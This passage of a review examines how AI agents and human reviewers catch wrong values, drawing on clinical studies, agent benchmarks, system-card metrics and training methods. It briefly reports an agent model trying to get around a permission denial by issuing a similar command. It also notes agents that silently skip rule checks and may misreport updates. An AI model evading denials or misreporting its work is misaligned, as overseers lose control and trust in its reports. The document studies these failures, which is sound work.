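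The check worked as intended in one airline conversation. It blocked the agent from changing a flight before verifying the customer's identity, and the agent then asked for identification and completed the task. Such cases were rare. The table shows the share of tasks that agents completed without breaking a rule.

| Model and desk | No check | Check | Check with company rules |
|---|---|---|---|
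| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 0.7% | 5.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, shop | 2.6% | 4.4% | 2.9% |

For these small gains, the agents used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens and made 1.6 to 2.2 times as many model calls. The check blocked up to 94% of forbidden actions, but the agents seldom found a permitted way to finish the task.

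The audit may make the agents look worse than they were. It flagged invented or unsupported identifiers in 93.7% of GPT-OSS-20B's shop conversations, but its definition covers any identifier the agent hadn't retrieved from the database, which could include an order number the customer had given correctly. This could affect the low rates of safe completion, which depend on the audit, but not the extra token use.

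The results provide little evidence about how a stronger, independent checker would perform, since both models were small and each reviewed its own work. A better checker would probably catch more skipped confirmations, which are visible in the transcript, but it still couldn't detect a second customer who was missing from the search results.

### Rules inside the database

A database can enforce rules, called constraints, by rejecting any write that breaks them. A constraint can require every patient number to be unique or every birthday to be in the past. Constraints apply no matter which program or agent makes the change.

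Companies often keep the more complicated rules in the software that sits between users and the database, and an agent that writes directly to the database bypasses them. In *When the Application Layer Is Disposable*, Kalumin and Deshpande (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Terra to each write database commands for six changes, with five attempts per change. Each change involved a rule that the database didn't enforce, such as a limit of five students per adviser. When the prompt didn't mention the rules, none of the 60 commands checked them.

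Listing the rules in the prompt helped, but not reliably. Four of the 60 commands still had no check, and one response was empty. Another 40 skipped any change that broke a rule, without reporting an error. An agent that doesn't look at how many rows changed could then tell a customer that it had updated a record when it had stored nothing. The other 15 raised an error, but some of their checks could fail when two agents write at the same moment, because both can find that an email address is free before either has stored it.

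Kalumin and Deshpande therefore want the database to enforce such rules. Their PostgreSQL prototype added little overhead compared with no enforcement, and it ran up to 2.41 times as fast as the better of the existing methods that enforce the rules correctly. So far it works only if every write goes through its own functions, so an agent can bypass it by sending an ordinary command.

Database constraints can block errors that make a record impossible, but not a plausible wrong birthday or an allergy that belongs to another patient. When the database rejects a write, the agent should check with the caller instead of changing the value until the database accepts it.

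### Remembering how people want to be asked

An agent could skip some confirmations if it had a person's standing preferences on record. A manager might want to approve every refund over £100 but never be asked about a change of address. Asking about these preferences once could replace dozens of later questions.

*Ask Now, Use Later* (Wu, Zou et al., 2026) tested whether agents ask for preferences they will need later. Its 20 simulated users had a total of 284 hidden preferences, such as avoiding crowded or loud events. The agent first helped each user with everyday tasks and could ask questions. It then had to make decisions while the user was offline, and each decision depended on one of the preferences.

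Without special instructions, eight models made the right decision 15–24% of the time. When the researchers gave them the relevant preference, they did so 83–97% of the time. Telling the models that they could ask about lasting preferences changed little, and six of the eight still asked about them in at most about one session in seven.

Requiring one question per session produced more questions but few useful ones. Seven models complied, and only 6–10% of their questions revealed a hidden preference. The models later followed 70–87% of the preferences they had learned, so the main difficulty was finding out what to remember. The test is a little harsh because it counted sensible questions about anything outside the hidden list as misses.

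Only two of the 284 preferences concerned confirmation, and Wu and colleagues draw no conclusions from them. No one has tested whether agents would ask people how often they want to be asked to confirm information, and then follow the answer. Developers can offer this choice as a setting in the software instead of relying on the agent to ask.

The clinic's receptionist can reasonably turn off questions about marketing preferences, but shouldn't be able to switch off allergy questions for Petrie.

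## Experiments with people asked to check

Simulated customers don't get bored, and many of them object to every wrong value they hear. Real people vary far more in how reliably they catch errors. In one study, medical transcriptionists removed 91% of the serious errors in dictated notes. In another, software testers rejected only 14% of the dangerous commands planted by researchers. The transcriptionists' job was to correct the text, and they normally work with the recording. The testers were busy with a programming task, and some had already clicked through dozens of harmless requests.

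### Doctors checking drafted messages

Biro and colleagues (2025) tested whether physicians notice errors in AI-drafted replies to patients' online messages. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, they gave 20 primary care physicians 18 messages with draft replies, which the physicians could edit before "sending". Four drafts contained errors. On average, the physicians missed two-thirds of these, and only one corrected all four.

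Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists the four errors. One draft misspelled the name of a medicine, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth mistook a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, for a stomach bug, and only five of the 20 physicians noticed. All four errors fall within a doctor's expertise, but a receptionist who signs off Petrie's record doesn't know her birthday, so the clinic should expect receptionists to catch an even smaller share of errors in that field.

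Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent the faulty drafts unedited. At least 65% missed each error, so at least another 20% edited the draft but left the error in. A hospital that treated edits as a sign of careful checking would have counted the physicians in this second group as careful.

After the test, 90% of the physicians called the drafts trustworthy and 75% called them safe to use. Biro and colleagues suggest that the physicians became less watchful because most of the drafts were fine. That is plausible, but testing it would take a second group whose drafts contained more errors. A group writing replies from scratch would also have helped, since some physicians might have missed the ketoacidosis even without a misleading draft.

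Doctors may take more care with real patients. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that clinicians in real-world pilots used few of the AI drafts and had to edit nearly all of those they used. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* summarises a study by Tai-Seale and colleagues of 10,679 replies. Doctors with access to drafts spent longer reading and no less time replying, and in the examples they kept the pleasantries but changed the substance. They evidently read those drafts, but reading time and edits don't measure how many errors they missed.

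### Errors that look normal

When researchers plant errors, they also choose how hard those errors are to spot. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) describes a trial in a children's emergency department that avoided this problem by following errors the AI had made on its own. The researchers randomly assigned 153 children to have discharge documents either assembled from standard templates or drafted by an AI model. They analyzed results for 117 children, 58 of whom had AI drafts.

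The drafts contained 22 additions that the child's record didn't support, and clinicians removed 18 of them (82%). The model had also spelled out 22 abbreviations wrongly, and clinicians corrected only six of those (27%).

Many medical abbreviations have several meanings. "MS", for example, can stand for multiple sclerosis, mitral stenosis or morphine sulfate. A clinician who reads about an invented symptom may remember that nobody mentioned it. A wrong expansion, like Petrie's wrong birthday, is harder to notice because it is plausible. It is a real medical term in a place where a medical term belongs.

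With so few errors, the true catch rate could range from about 13% to 48% for abbreviations and from 61% to 93% for additions. These ranges don't overlap, so the difference is probably real, although several of the errors may have come from the same clinician or abbreviation.

Clinicians may also have noticed some of the wrong expansions and decided they didn't matter. The trial found no seriously consequential discrepancy in any of the 117 final records. But 58 AI-drafted documents are too few to rule out a serious error in one document in 20.

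The clinicians edited 48 of the 58 drafts, but Yesil argues that hospitals should measure checking by comparing the unedited drafts with the final records to see which errors survive, rather than by counting edited drafts. Sign-off may correct closer to 27% than 82% of plausible wrong values.

### Checking with the source at hand

*For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI scribes in dentistry and wider healthcare, gives a much more encouraging result. It reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes made with speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%, but the paper doesn't say who reviewed the notes. The figures come from *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018), in which doctors account for only a small part of the improvement.

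Zhou and colleagues studied 217 notes that 144 doctors at two American health care organisations had dictated in 2016. Software turned each dictation into text, a professional transcriptionist corrected it, and the doctor reviewed and signed the result. The researchers replayed each recording at different speeds to make their own transcript, then compared that transcript with all three versions. They called an error clinically significant if it could plausibly change how a reader understood the note and so affect the patient's care.

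| | After the software | After the transcriptionist | After the doctor signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes with a clinically significant error | 138 (63.6%) | 32 (14.7%) | 17 (7.8%) |
| Clinically significant errors | 468 | 41 | 21 |
| Errors in drug names and doses | 186 | 15 | 6 |
| Errors in numbers | 214 | 12 | 10 |

An error can appear in more than one row. The transcriptionists removed 91% of the clinically significant errors, and the doctors removed about half of the rest. The doctors may not be worse at checking, because they received only the errors that the transcriptionists had missed, which were probably the hardest to spot. The counts also don't show whether the reviewers introduced new errors.

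The doctors removed more than half of the remaining drug errors but only two of the 12 wrong numbers. A doctor knows which drug a patient should be taking, but may not remember the exact figures. Half of the doctors' signatures came more than 23 hours after the corrected note, so memory can't have helped much. Transcriptionists normally listen to the dictation while they edit, so they don't have to rely on memory.

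One error passed through all three stages. A doctor dictated a prescription for oxycodone, an opioid, every four hours "as needed" for pain. The software dropped "as needed", and neither the transcriptionist nor the doctor put it back. The signed note described scheduled doses, which are also a normal way to prescribe painkillers.

The 2016 software got about 7% of words wrong, and many of its errors were absurd. In one note, "follow up in 3 to 5 d" became "neck veins are evaluated". Reviewers who see such nonsense in nearly every note have good reason to stay alert. AI drafts today are more fluent, so the 91% figure may not apply to them, even if the reviewer has the recording.

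Doctors can also improve AI drafts when they can check the source. In *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, Takayama, Sado and colleagues (2026) asked 17 doctors at Kyoto University Hospital to write discharge documents for six simulated eye patients. Eight doctors edited AI drafts and nine wrote the documents themselves. Both groups could consult the patients' records. Specialists then rated each document from 0 to 10.

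| Document | AI draft before editing | AI draft after editing | Written without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discharge summary | 6.0 | 7.8 | 6.9 |
| Referral letter | 5.3 | 8.0 | 6.8 |

The edited drafts scored highest for both summaries and referrals, although their lead over doctors' own summaries was not statistically significant in the main analysis. Editing a summary took about a minute less than writing one, while editing a referral took almost a minute more, but neither difference was statistically significant. Only one specialist rated each case, and the specialists could often guess which group a document came from. The overall rating also mixes accuracy with style, so the improvement doesn't show what share of the drafts' errors the doctors corrected.

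Editing can also make a record less complete by removing correct information. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, Song, Park and colleagues compared AI drafts, edited drafts and notes written by hand at a South Korean hospital. For completeness, the unedited drafts scored 4.34 out of 5, the edited drafts 4.23 and the handwritten notes 4.03, according to JUCM, an urgent-care journal. The doctors may have cut details they considered unimportant.

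### What clinicians change

Clinicians' edits offer some evidence of where AI drafts go wrong. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, compared drafts from two commercial AI scribes with the final notes for 200 visits at the University of California, Irvine. They divided the changes into 713 edited passages and recorded what each one concerned:

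- orders for tests and procedures (40.0%)
- symptoms (30.3%)
- medication (27.3%)
- diagnoses (25.9%)
- names, ages and other identifying details (8.8%)
- abbreviations (4.5%)

Clinicians mostly changed facts. Only 7.2% of the passages involved changes of tone or certainty, though a passage could fall into several categories. In one example, the scribe had written that a patient took "one pump" of the epilepsy drug Keppra twice a day, and the clinician changed this to 500 mg. A clinician can easily spot that error because Keppra doesn't come in pumps, but 50 mg in place of 500 mg would have been harder to notice.

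Besides correcting mistakes, clinicians added details that mattered in their specialty, shortened long passages and replaced patients' words with medical terms. The abbreviation category includes stylistic changes, such as "right arm" to "R arm", so its 4.5% can't be compared with the wrong expansions in the children's emergency department.

Guo and colleagues chose only notes that clinicians had edited and didn't look for remaining errors, so their counts, like case reports, leave out errors that nobody noticed. For example, if clinicians corrected 60 of 100 wrong doses but only five of 100 wrong birthdays, doses would account for 92% of the corrections, but most of the remaining errors would be birthdays.

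Careful editing also takes time. O'Kane and colleagues cite simulations in which clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft. At that rate, a doctor who sees 30 patients a day would spend two and a quarter hours editing, and so has an obvious reason to skim.

### Fifty requests later

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can ask the user for permission before running a command. Anthropic's article *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test of these requests with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through each session, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only the displayed text changed, so approving the request did no harm.

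Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected the command. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. If the decline was steady, each request reduced the rate by roughly 2.4%, much less than the one-tenth assumed for confirmation fatigue in the clinic example. But attention in this test was already so low at the start that it could not fall much further.

Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomly assigned the number of requests each tester saw before the dangerous one. If it didn't, testers who click quickly may have gotten through more requests, so those who had seen 50 could have been less careful from the start. In that case, repetition would explain only part of the decline.

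The catch rate probably doesn't apply to a clinic. A tester has to work out what a line of code would do, while Petrie only has to recognise her own birthday. The testers also worked in an environment built for the study, so none of their own files were at risk. They knew someone was evaluating them, but not that the test was about dangerous commands. Anthropic published the figures to justify replacing most permission requests with an automatic check, so it had an interest in showing that human review works badly.

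The same article reports that ordinary users approve 97% of permission requests. Even careful users would approve most requests because, as Anthropic acknowledges, most are probably for safe, routine commands. Suppose users should refuse 10 of every 1,000 requests. A perfect reviewer would approve 99%, and someone who approved everything without reading would approve 100%. A user who approves 97% refuses 30 requests, which could include all ten dangerous ones or none.

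An approval rate can't measure attention unless somebody knows how many requests should have been refused. A receptionist who approves 98% of the clinic's records may be doing excellent work if 98% of them are correct. Planting errors in the records or later comparing the records with the recordings solves this problem.

Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before some larger tasks. Many of them may want a different approach rather than have caught an error, but the figure shows that people who approve nearly every command will still push back on some requests. Plans may get more attention because they appear less often, are easier to understand, or lead to results users care more about. The two percentages can't show which reason matters most.

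### Three causes of ignored requests

Hospital software warns doctors about drug interactions, allergies and overdue tests, and doctors dismiss many of these alerts. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) used health records to test two possible reasons. One is overload, which comes from the amount and difficulty of the work and the effort of telling useful alerts from useless ones. The other is desensitisation, or habituation, in which people respond less to an alert because they have seen it before.

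It helps to treat the low share of useful alerts as a separate cause, because it calls for a different remedy.

| Cause | What happens | What should help |
|---|---|---|
| Habituation | People stop taking in a request that they have seen many times | Repeating the same request less often |
| Workload | People have too little time for each request | Fewer records per reviewer, or a quieter moment |
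| Few true alarms | People learn that the value is almost always right | Asking only when there is a real doubt |

Most of the evidence does not separate these causes. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (2026) cites a study by Slight and colleagues in British hospitals. Nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift reported a greater loss of vigilance and overrode more alerts than those who received fewer than 10. But nurses with sicker patients probably receive more alerts and also have less time for each, so workload alone could explain the difference.

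Research on bedside and wearable monitors gives more weight to false alarms. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* covers 48 studies of alerts. Thirty reported negative effects, 14 reported positive effects and four reported both. Several linked alarm fatigue and weaker staff responses to frequent alerts that rarely signalled a real problem. Some staff switched alarms off or avoided using them. False alarms also add work, so even these studies don't fully separate their effect from that of workload.

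The timing of an alert can also affect how people respond to it. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, a clinician explains that an alert about a patient's resuscitation status appears when clinicians open the chart to look for something else. The alert may be correct and important, but at that moment they want to dismiss it. According to another remark in the study, some clinicians weren't tired of their alerts because they had never relied on them.

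The decline in Anthropic's test could have any of the three causes. After 50 requests, a tester had seen the same kind of box 50 times, had worked for longer, and had learned that the requests were harmless. To separate the causes, researchers would have to change one at a time. For example, they could give two groups the same number of records to check, with errors in 1% of one group's records and 20% of the other's.

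When true alarms are rare, ignoring alarms can be a reasonable choice. If reading a request takes 10 seconds and one value in 20 is wrong, a perfect reviewer spends 200 seconds for each error found. If only one value in 1,000 is wrong, each error takes nearly three hours to find, and reminders to pay attention won't change that. A receptionist with a queue at the desk may decide that the time is better spent on the queue, though someone else bears the harm if that is a mistake.

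### Slowing down for doubtful words

Directing people's attention to the values most likely to be wrong can make better use of it. Nowrin and Vertanen (2025), in *Using Confidence Scores to Improve Eyes-free Detection of Speech Recognition Errors*, tested this with 48 people recruited online. Each read 40 short sentences aloud, ten for each version of the test. Google's speech recogniser transcribed each sentence, and a synthetic voice read the transcription back once. The participant then judged whether it matched the original sentence.

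In two of the four versions, when the recogniser's confidence fell below 0.93, the system either slowed the read-back voice by 30% or played a beep before the read-back.

| Read-back | Correct judgements | Time to listen and answer |
|---|---|---|
| Normal speed | 80% | 4.5 seconds |
| Always slow | 76% | 5.4 seconds |
| Slow only when the recogniser was unsure | 85% | 4.9 seconds |
| Beep when the recogniser was unsure | 79% | 5.4 seconds |

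Selective slowing did best, but only its lead over constant slowing was statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't establish that selective slowing beats an ordinary read-back. The results do suggest that constant slowing is a poor idea, since it took longer and brought no measurable benefit.

These percentages are higher than a repair rate would be, because they also count correct sentences that participants accepted. When participants reported an error, they also had to mark where it was, and across all versions they located only 49% of the wrong, missing or extra words. That is well below the 78% of wrong read-backs that air traffic controllers corrected, although the participants could hear each sentence only once.

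Participants located 62% of the missing words, 49% of the substituted words and 2% of the extra ones. They could compare what they heard with the complete sentence, which may explain why they did best on missing words despite the evidence that omissions are hard to spot in medical records. Petrie has no complete version to compare her record with.

The cue also depends on the confidence score. In a pilot test, the 0.93 threshold flagged 85% of the sentences with an error and 25% of the correct ones. The other 15% of wrong sentences would have played at normal speed, and listeners who know what slow speech means may assume that a sentence at normal speed is correct. If the clinic's agent gives "thirtieth" a high confidence score, it will read the wrong date to Petrie at normal speed. The experiment had too few errors in each version to measure how often this happened.

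Selective slowing added only a third of a second per sentence, so a clinic could try it with little delay. The closest equivalent on a screen would be to highlight the doubtful field. Highlighting may not bring the same benefit, because a receptionist who knows that a value is doubtful still needs a way to find the right one.

### Asking less often and asking again

Asking people to check less often is the obvious remedy for fatigue, and the falling catch rate in Anthropic's test supports it indirectly. But none of the experiments described here cut the number of requests and counted how many more errors people caught. *Integrating clinical decision support systems* reports that three ways of managing alerts proved workable at single hospitals: ranking alerts by severity, making doctors give a reason for overriding serious ones, and using software that learns which alerts each prescriber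 responds to. This doesn't show that they improved safety. For example, if doctors wrongly ignore allergy alerts, software that learns from their behaviour will start to hide those alerts.

A summary of the whole record replaces several requests with one. The high rejection rate for Claude's plans gives some hope that people read a summary more closely than a stream of small requests. The recordings of pilots and controllers suggest the opposite, since long instructions produced a disproportionate share of wrong read-backs. The medium may explain part of this difference, because a person can reread a list on a screen, while a caller has to remember six spoken values to object to one of them.

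The agent can also ask for the value again without reading it back, then compare the two answers. Repeating a phone number makes the caller think of it, whereas a caller can say yes to a read-back without listening. Suppose the agent mishears 5% of phone numbers the first time, and 5% of the repetitions of numbers it first heard correctly. Suppose also that after mishearing a number, it mishears the repetition 44% of the time, the rate that Krahmer and colleagues cite for older systems, and that it hears the same wrong digits in half of those cases.

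| What happens in 1,000 calls | First answer wrong | First answer right |
|---|---|---|
| All calls | 50 | 950 |
| The two answers differ | 39 | 48 |
| The two answers match | 11 | 902 |

The agent would detect 78% of the wrong numbers without relying on the caller to notice the error. But in more than half of the 87 mismatches, the first number would be right, so the agent should ask a third time instead of trusting the second answer. Every caller would also have to give the number twice, which takes longer than saying yes. The method can't help if the caller has the number wrong, or if the agent mishears an unfamiliar name the same way every time.

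In Ray and Barres's simulated calls, wrong values were corrected about as often when the caller spelled the value as when the agent read it back. But the test left out callers who say yes without listening, and asking again should help most with them.

A reviewer who wasn't on the call can't supply the value a second time, but can listen to the caller giving it. The clinic's software could attach a few seconds of the recording to each important field. The receptionist would then hear Petrie say "the thirteenth of May" while looking at 30 May on the form, which is much closer to how the transcriptionists worked than to approving a finished record. Playing four seconds for each of three fields adds 12 seconds per call, about as long as a laboratory read-back. These clips wouldn't reveal her penicillin allergy if the field were blank, because the software can't attach a clip unless it has found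 the remark that belongs there.

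## Training experiments and measures of confirmation

A clinic that tries slower read-backs, audio clips or fewer questions has to measure whether its records improve. The choice of measure matters even more when a developer trains an agent, because training pushes the agent towards whatever scores well.

### What to measure

Many tests report task success, the share of conversations in which the agent got everything right. This table shows what that score can leave out, using 1,000 invented calls to each of two agents. Each call has at most one error, and the loss from each error is the same as in the clinic example (£1 for a marketing preference, £20 for a phone number and £2,000 for an allergy).

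| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Calls with every field right | 950 | 950 |
| Wrong marketing preferences | 40 | 10 |
| Wrong phone numbers | 9 | 30 |
| Missed allergies | 1 | 10 |
| Total loss | £2,220 | £20,610 |

Both agents succeed in 95% of calls, but agent B's errors cost nine times as much. Dividing the total cost of the errors by the number of calls gives a wrong-write rate weighted by loss, which is £2.22 per call for agent A and £20.61 for agent B.

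Rare errors dominate this measure. A second missed allergy would nearly double agent A's loss, and another 1,000 calls could easily include two missed allergies or none. A test should therefore include many more callers with allergies than the clinic normally gets, then weight the results to match the usual mix of calls.

Four other measures help explain where the loss comes from and what it costs to reduce it:

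- the share of wrong values that trigger a confirmation
- the repair rate
- the share of confirmations that were needless
- the time per conversation, including calls that people abandon

The share of errors that confirmation fixes is the share the agent checks multiplied by the share of those it repairs. In Ray and Barres's simulated calls, OpenAI's model checked 66% of the values it had misheard and repaired 27% of those, so its checks fixed only about 18% of the errors. It also helps to count the correct values that a confirmation made wrong, which Ray and Barres didn't report.

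A count of needless confirmations has to be based on what the agent could have known when it asked, not on whether the entry was already right. In the clinic example, 98% of questions about allergies concern an entry that was already right, yet each question prevents £14 of expected loss. A company can group its questions by field and confidence, check how often the values in each group were wrong, and apply the cost rule to each group. By that method, every question about marketing preferences is needless, including the few that correct a mistake.

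### Calculating whether a question was worth asking

The value of a question is easier to calculate when software can work out the best decision with and without the answer. Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, used this idea to build Ask2Decide, a set of 43 planning tasks such as routing vehicles and rostering nurses. The agent receives a short request and incomplete records, and an operator, played by a person or a language model, has the missing facts. In one task, the records allow a vehicle to return by 11:40, but the operator knows it must be back by 10:00.

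A solver, which is a program that finds the best plan for a fully stated problem, scores each plan. The best plan has a loss of 0 and a plan that nobody could carry out has a loss of 1. For any other plan, the loss is the fraction by which it falls short of the best one, up to a maximum of 1. The value of a fact is its regret:

Δ = min<sub>x</sub> max{ℓ₀(x), ℓ₁(x)}

Here ℓ₀(x) is the loss of plan x if the fact doesn't hold, and ℓ₁(x) is the loss if it does. The solver picks the plan whose larger loss is smallest. Regret is that plan's larger loss, which the agent risks by not asking. If the same plan is best in both cases, the regret is zero.

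A fact can lower the best possible profit and still have no regret. In a task about blending sweets, the true price of glucose syrup lowers the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800, but the best blend stays the same, so the agent gains nothing by asking about it. The true price of maltose changes the best blend and has a regret of 0.093.

Regret also depends on what else the agent knows. For the 10:00 deadline, regret is 0.353 when the agent has only the records and 0.007 when it knows every other hidden fact. For a 25-minute limit on each passenger's ride, regret rises from 0 to 0.141.

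Tang and colleagues also planted 95 "twins", facts that resemble important ones but leave the best plan unchanged. The twin of the 10:00 deadline is a 10:40 deadline for the other vehicle. An agent that asks about everything will learn both kinds equally often, while one that thinks about its plan should learn more of the important facts. The operator answers only questions about specific objects, so the agent can't collect all the facts by asking whether there is anything else.

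The main score is the loss of the first plan, because an agent that never asked can still learn from a rejection that something is wrong. The table shows the results with a simulated operator.

| Model | First plans that nobody could carry out | Loss of first plan | Loss when told every fact | Important facts learned | Twins learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 58% | 0.60 | 0.03 | 52% | 41% |
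| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 79% | 0.80 | 0.06 | 39% | 32% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 81% | 0.82 | 0.26 | 43% | 38% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 98% | 0.98 | 0.17 | 3% | 0% |

The models could solve most of the problems once they had the facts, but they were poor at working out which facts they needed. Asking more questions didn't fix this. On 17 of the larger tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol asked about 11 questions per task and learned 37% of the important facts and 39% of the twins. Each model ran only once per task, so small differences between models mean little.

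### Adapting the test to record fields

When writing to a record, the agent would choose an entry instead of a plan. A program would then run the later steps that use the entry, such as reminders and prescriptions, and add up the losses for each possible true value.

Suppose the agent can't tell whether Petrie reported a penicillin allergy. With the invented figures used earlier, writing "penicillin" risks £50, writing "none" risks £2,000, and leaving the field blank costs £5 either way because a nurse will ask later. Leaving it blank is safest, so the regret is £5. If the form didn't allow a blank, the regret would be £50.

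Regret does not include the probability that a value is wrong, so an agent that is 60% sure of a phone number has the same regret as one that is 99.9% sure, although only the first has much reason to ask. A test of confirmations would need to combine the losses with this probability, as the cost rule does.

Twin test calls would work well here. Both calls could contain the same muffled digit in a phone number, but in one the clinic will text an urgent test result to that number, and in the other the number is a spare that the clinic's software never uses. An agent that asks equally often in both calls is responding to how the digit sounds and ignoring how much an error would matter. The weakness of this method is that somebody has to list the later uses of each field, and leaving one out makes the field look less important than it is.

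### How often OpenAI's agents ask

OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), a safety report on an early agent that controlled a web browser, lists mistakes by the model as one of three areas of risk. Keegan reports in *OpenAI’s “Operator” is here to slowly take over your computer* that the agent made a consequential mistake 13% of the time in early testing. The examples are an email to the wrong person and a faulty medication reminder. A wrong value in a single field could cause either mistake.

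OpenAI's card for a later version of Operator lists several defences against such mistakes. The agent asks for confirmation before finalising a transaction, refuses the riskiest tasks, and requires a "watch mode" on sensitive sites such as email.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives scores for confirmation during computer use. The largest model, Sol, scored 0.98 for financial transactions, 0.99 for high-stakes communication and 0.93 for a general category. The general score ranged only from 0.91 to 0.94 across seven models, starting with GPT-5.2.

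OpenAI doesn't define these scores. If they measure the share of risky actions that the agent paused to confirm, an agent that asked before every click would score 1.00. The card doesn't report how often the agent asked needless questions.

Another test in the same card measures whether a model overwrites changes the user has made. Sol scored 0.83 for avoiding overwrites, but only 0.44 for avoiding them and also completing the task correctly. The second score can help because a model that does nothing can do well on the first.

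OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) measures outcomes rather than the questions agents ask. The agents worked in email, sales and project-management software, where ambiguous instructions and similar-looking items made mistakes easy. Each model did the tasks with and without a written policy on when to stop for the user's approval. The table shows how often something went wrong.

| Outcome | Sol, no policy | Sol, policy | Astra, no policy | Astra, policy |
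|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any unintended outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Unauthorised message to an outsider | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Leaked data | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |

The policy prevented more than half of Sol's failures but made little difference to Astra, which did better without the policy than Sol did with it. OpenAI trained Astra to take care with consequential actions, which may have made the written rule less important. The table doesn't include the number of questions each model asked, so it's unclear whether Astra asked more questions or just made fewer mistakes. The tasks were deliberately hard, so the percentages don't apply to everyday use.

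Asking also achieves little if the agent ignores the answer. OpenAI also tested what agents did after a second model denied them permission for an action. Sol tried to get around the denial in 5% of runs, mostly by issuing a similar command, and Astra never did.

All these tests measure whether an agent asks permission before acting. An agent can pass them all by asking before every purchase and message, and still store 30 May as Petrie's birthday without confirming the date.

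### Training on the turns that follow

In preference training, developers show a model pairs of replies with the better one labeled, and adjust the model to make replies like that one more likely. A person who compares the two replies without seeing how the conversation continues may choose a full answer over a clarifying question, because the question hasn't helped anyone yet.

An early alternative, which Nguyen-Hien and colleagues cite, is *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* by Zhang, Knox and Choi (2025), who judge a question by the conversation it leads to. Suppose a patient with two bookings asks, "When is my appointment?" A direct answer gives one date, which is right for only one of the two appointments the patient might mean. The question "With the doctor or the nurse?" leads to the right answer in both cases, so it gets the better label.

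If the patient has only one booking, answering directly and asking a question both lead to the right date. The comparison must then penalize the extra turn, or it will not favor the direct answer.

### Reinforcement learning with a simulated customer

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, receives a score called a reward, and changes so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. In *MUA-RL*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) used this method to train open models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters to serve customers.

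Zhao and colleagues first had each model imitate about 2,000 synthetic conversations to teach it basic tool use. The model then practised on 165 shop and airline tasks from τ-bench, with GPT-4o playing the customer and at most 30 turns per conversation. It attempted each task eight times. An attempt earned a reward of 1 if it completed the task and 0 if it didn't. τ-bench normally also checks that the agent tells the customer certain facts, but the researchers dropped this requirement because it interfered with learning.

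The training method compares the eight attempts with one another:

A<sub>i</sub> = (r<sub>i</sub> − mean) / standard deviation

Here r<sub>i</sub> is the reward for attempt i, and A<sub>i</sub> determines how strongly training moves the model towards or away from what it did in that attempt. If two of eight attempts succeed, A<sub>i</sub> is about +1.7 for each success and about −0.6 for each failure. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, the model learns nothing from comparing them.

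The table shows the 32-billion-parameter model's success rates on τ²-bench.

| Training | Shop | Airline | Phone company |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.2% | 23.5% | 24.8% |
| Imitation only | 58.2% | 31.1% | 19.3% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 61.6% | 41.0% | 28.1% |
| Both | 67.3% | 45.4% | 28.3% |

The model had trained on shop and airline tasks, so the phone company tasks are the better test of whether its skills carry over to new work. The gain on those tasks was only 3.5 percentage points.

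The results provide little evidence about confirmation. Like τ-bench's usual score, the reward doesn't penalize a skipped confirmation if the agent guesses right. It doesn't penalize questions either. Conversations got longer early in training and settled at about 21 to 23 turns, but Zhao and colleagues don't report how many of those turns were questions.

The trained models also transferred fewer customers to human staff. Zhao and colleagues see this as a gain in efficiency, and it may be, but it could also reflect more guessing. If a transfer receives no reward, a model that is unsure of an extracted value does better to guess, because a guess is sometimes rewarded.

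### Rewriting the instructions

A developer can also improve the agent's written instructions and leave the model alone. Ma, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Communication Policy Evolution for Proactive LLM Agents*, automated this. Their agents received vague versions of tasks such as repairing software, planning a trip or serving customers. They could ask for missing details in ordinary text or create a form for the user to fill in. The method repeats these steps:

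1. The agent attempts a batch of tasks with the current instructions.
2. A language model reads the conversations, the scores and the full task descriptions, and proposes an edit.
3. The agent attempts the same batch with the edited instructions, and the edit survives only if the average score rises.
4. The agent attempts a separate set of tasks with the surviving version, which replaces the best one so far only if it scores higher there too.

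The final instructions had the highest task success in eight of nine comparisons and tied for highest in the ninth. With DeepSeek-V3.2 as the agent, the score for software repair rose from 0.140 to 0.214. The gains on τ²-bench were 0.04 or less.

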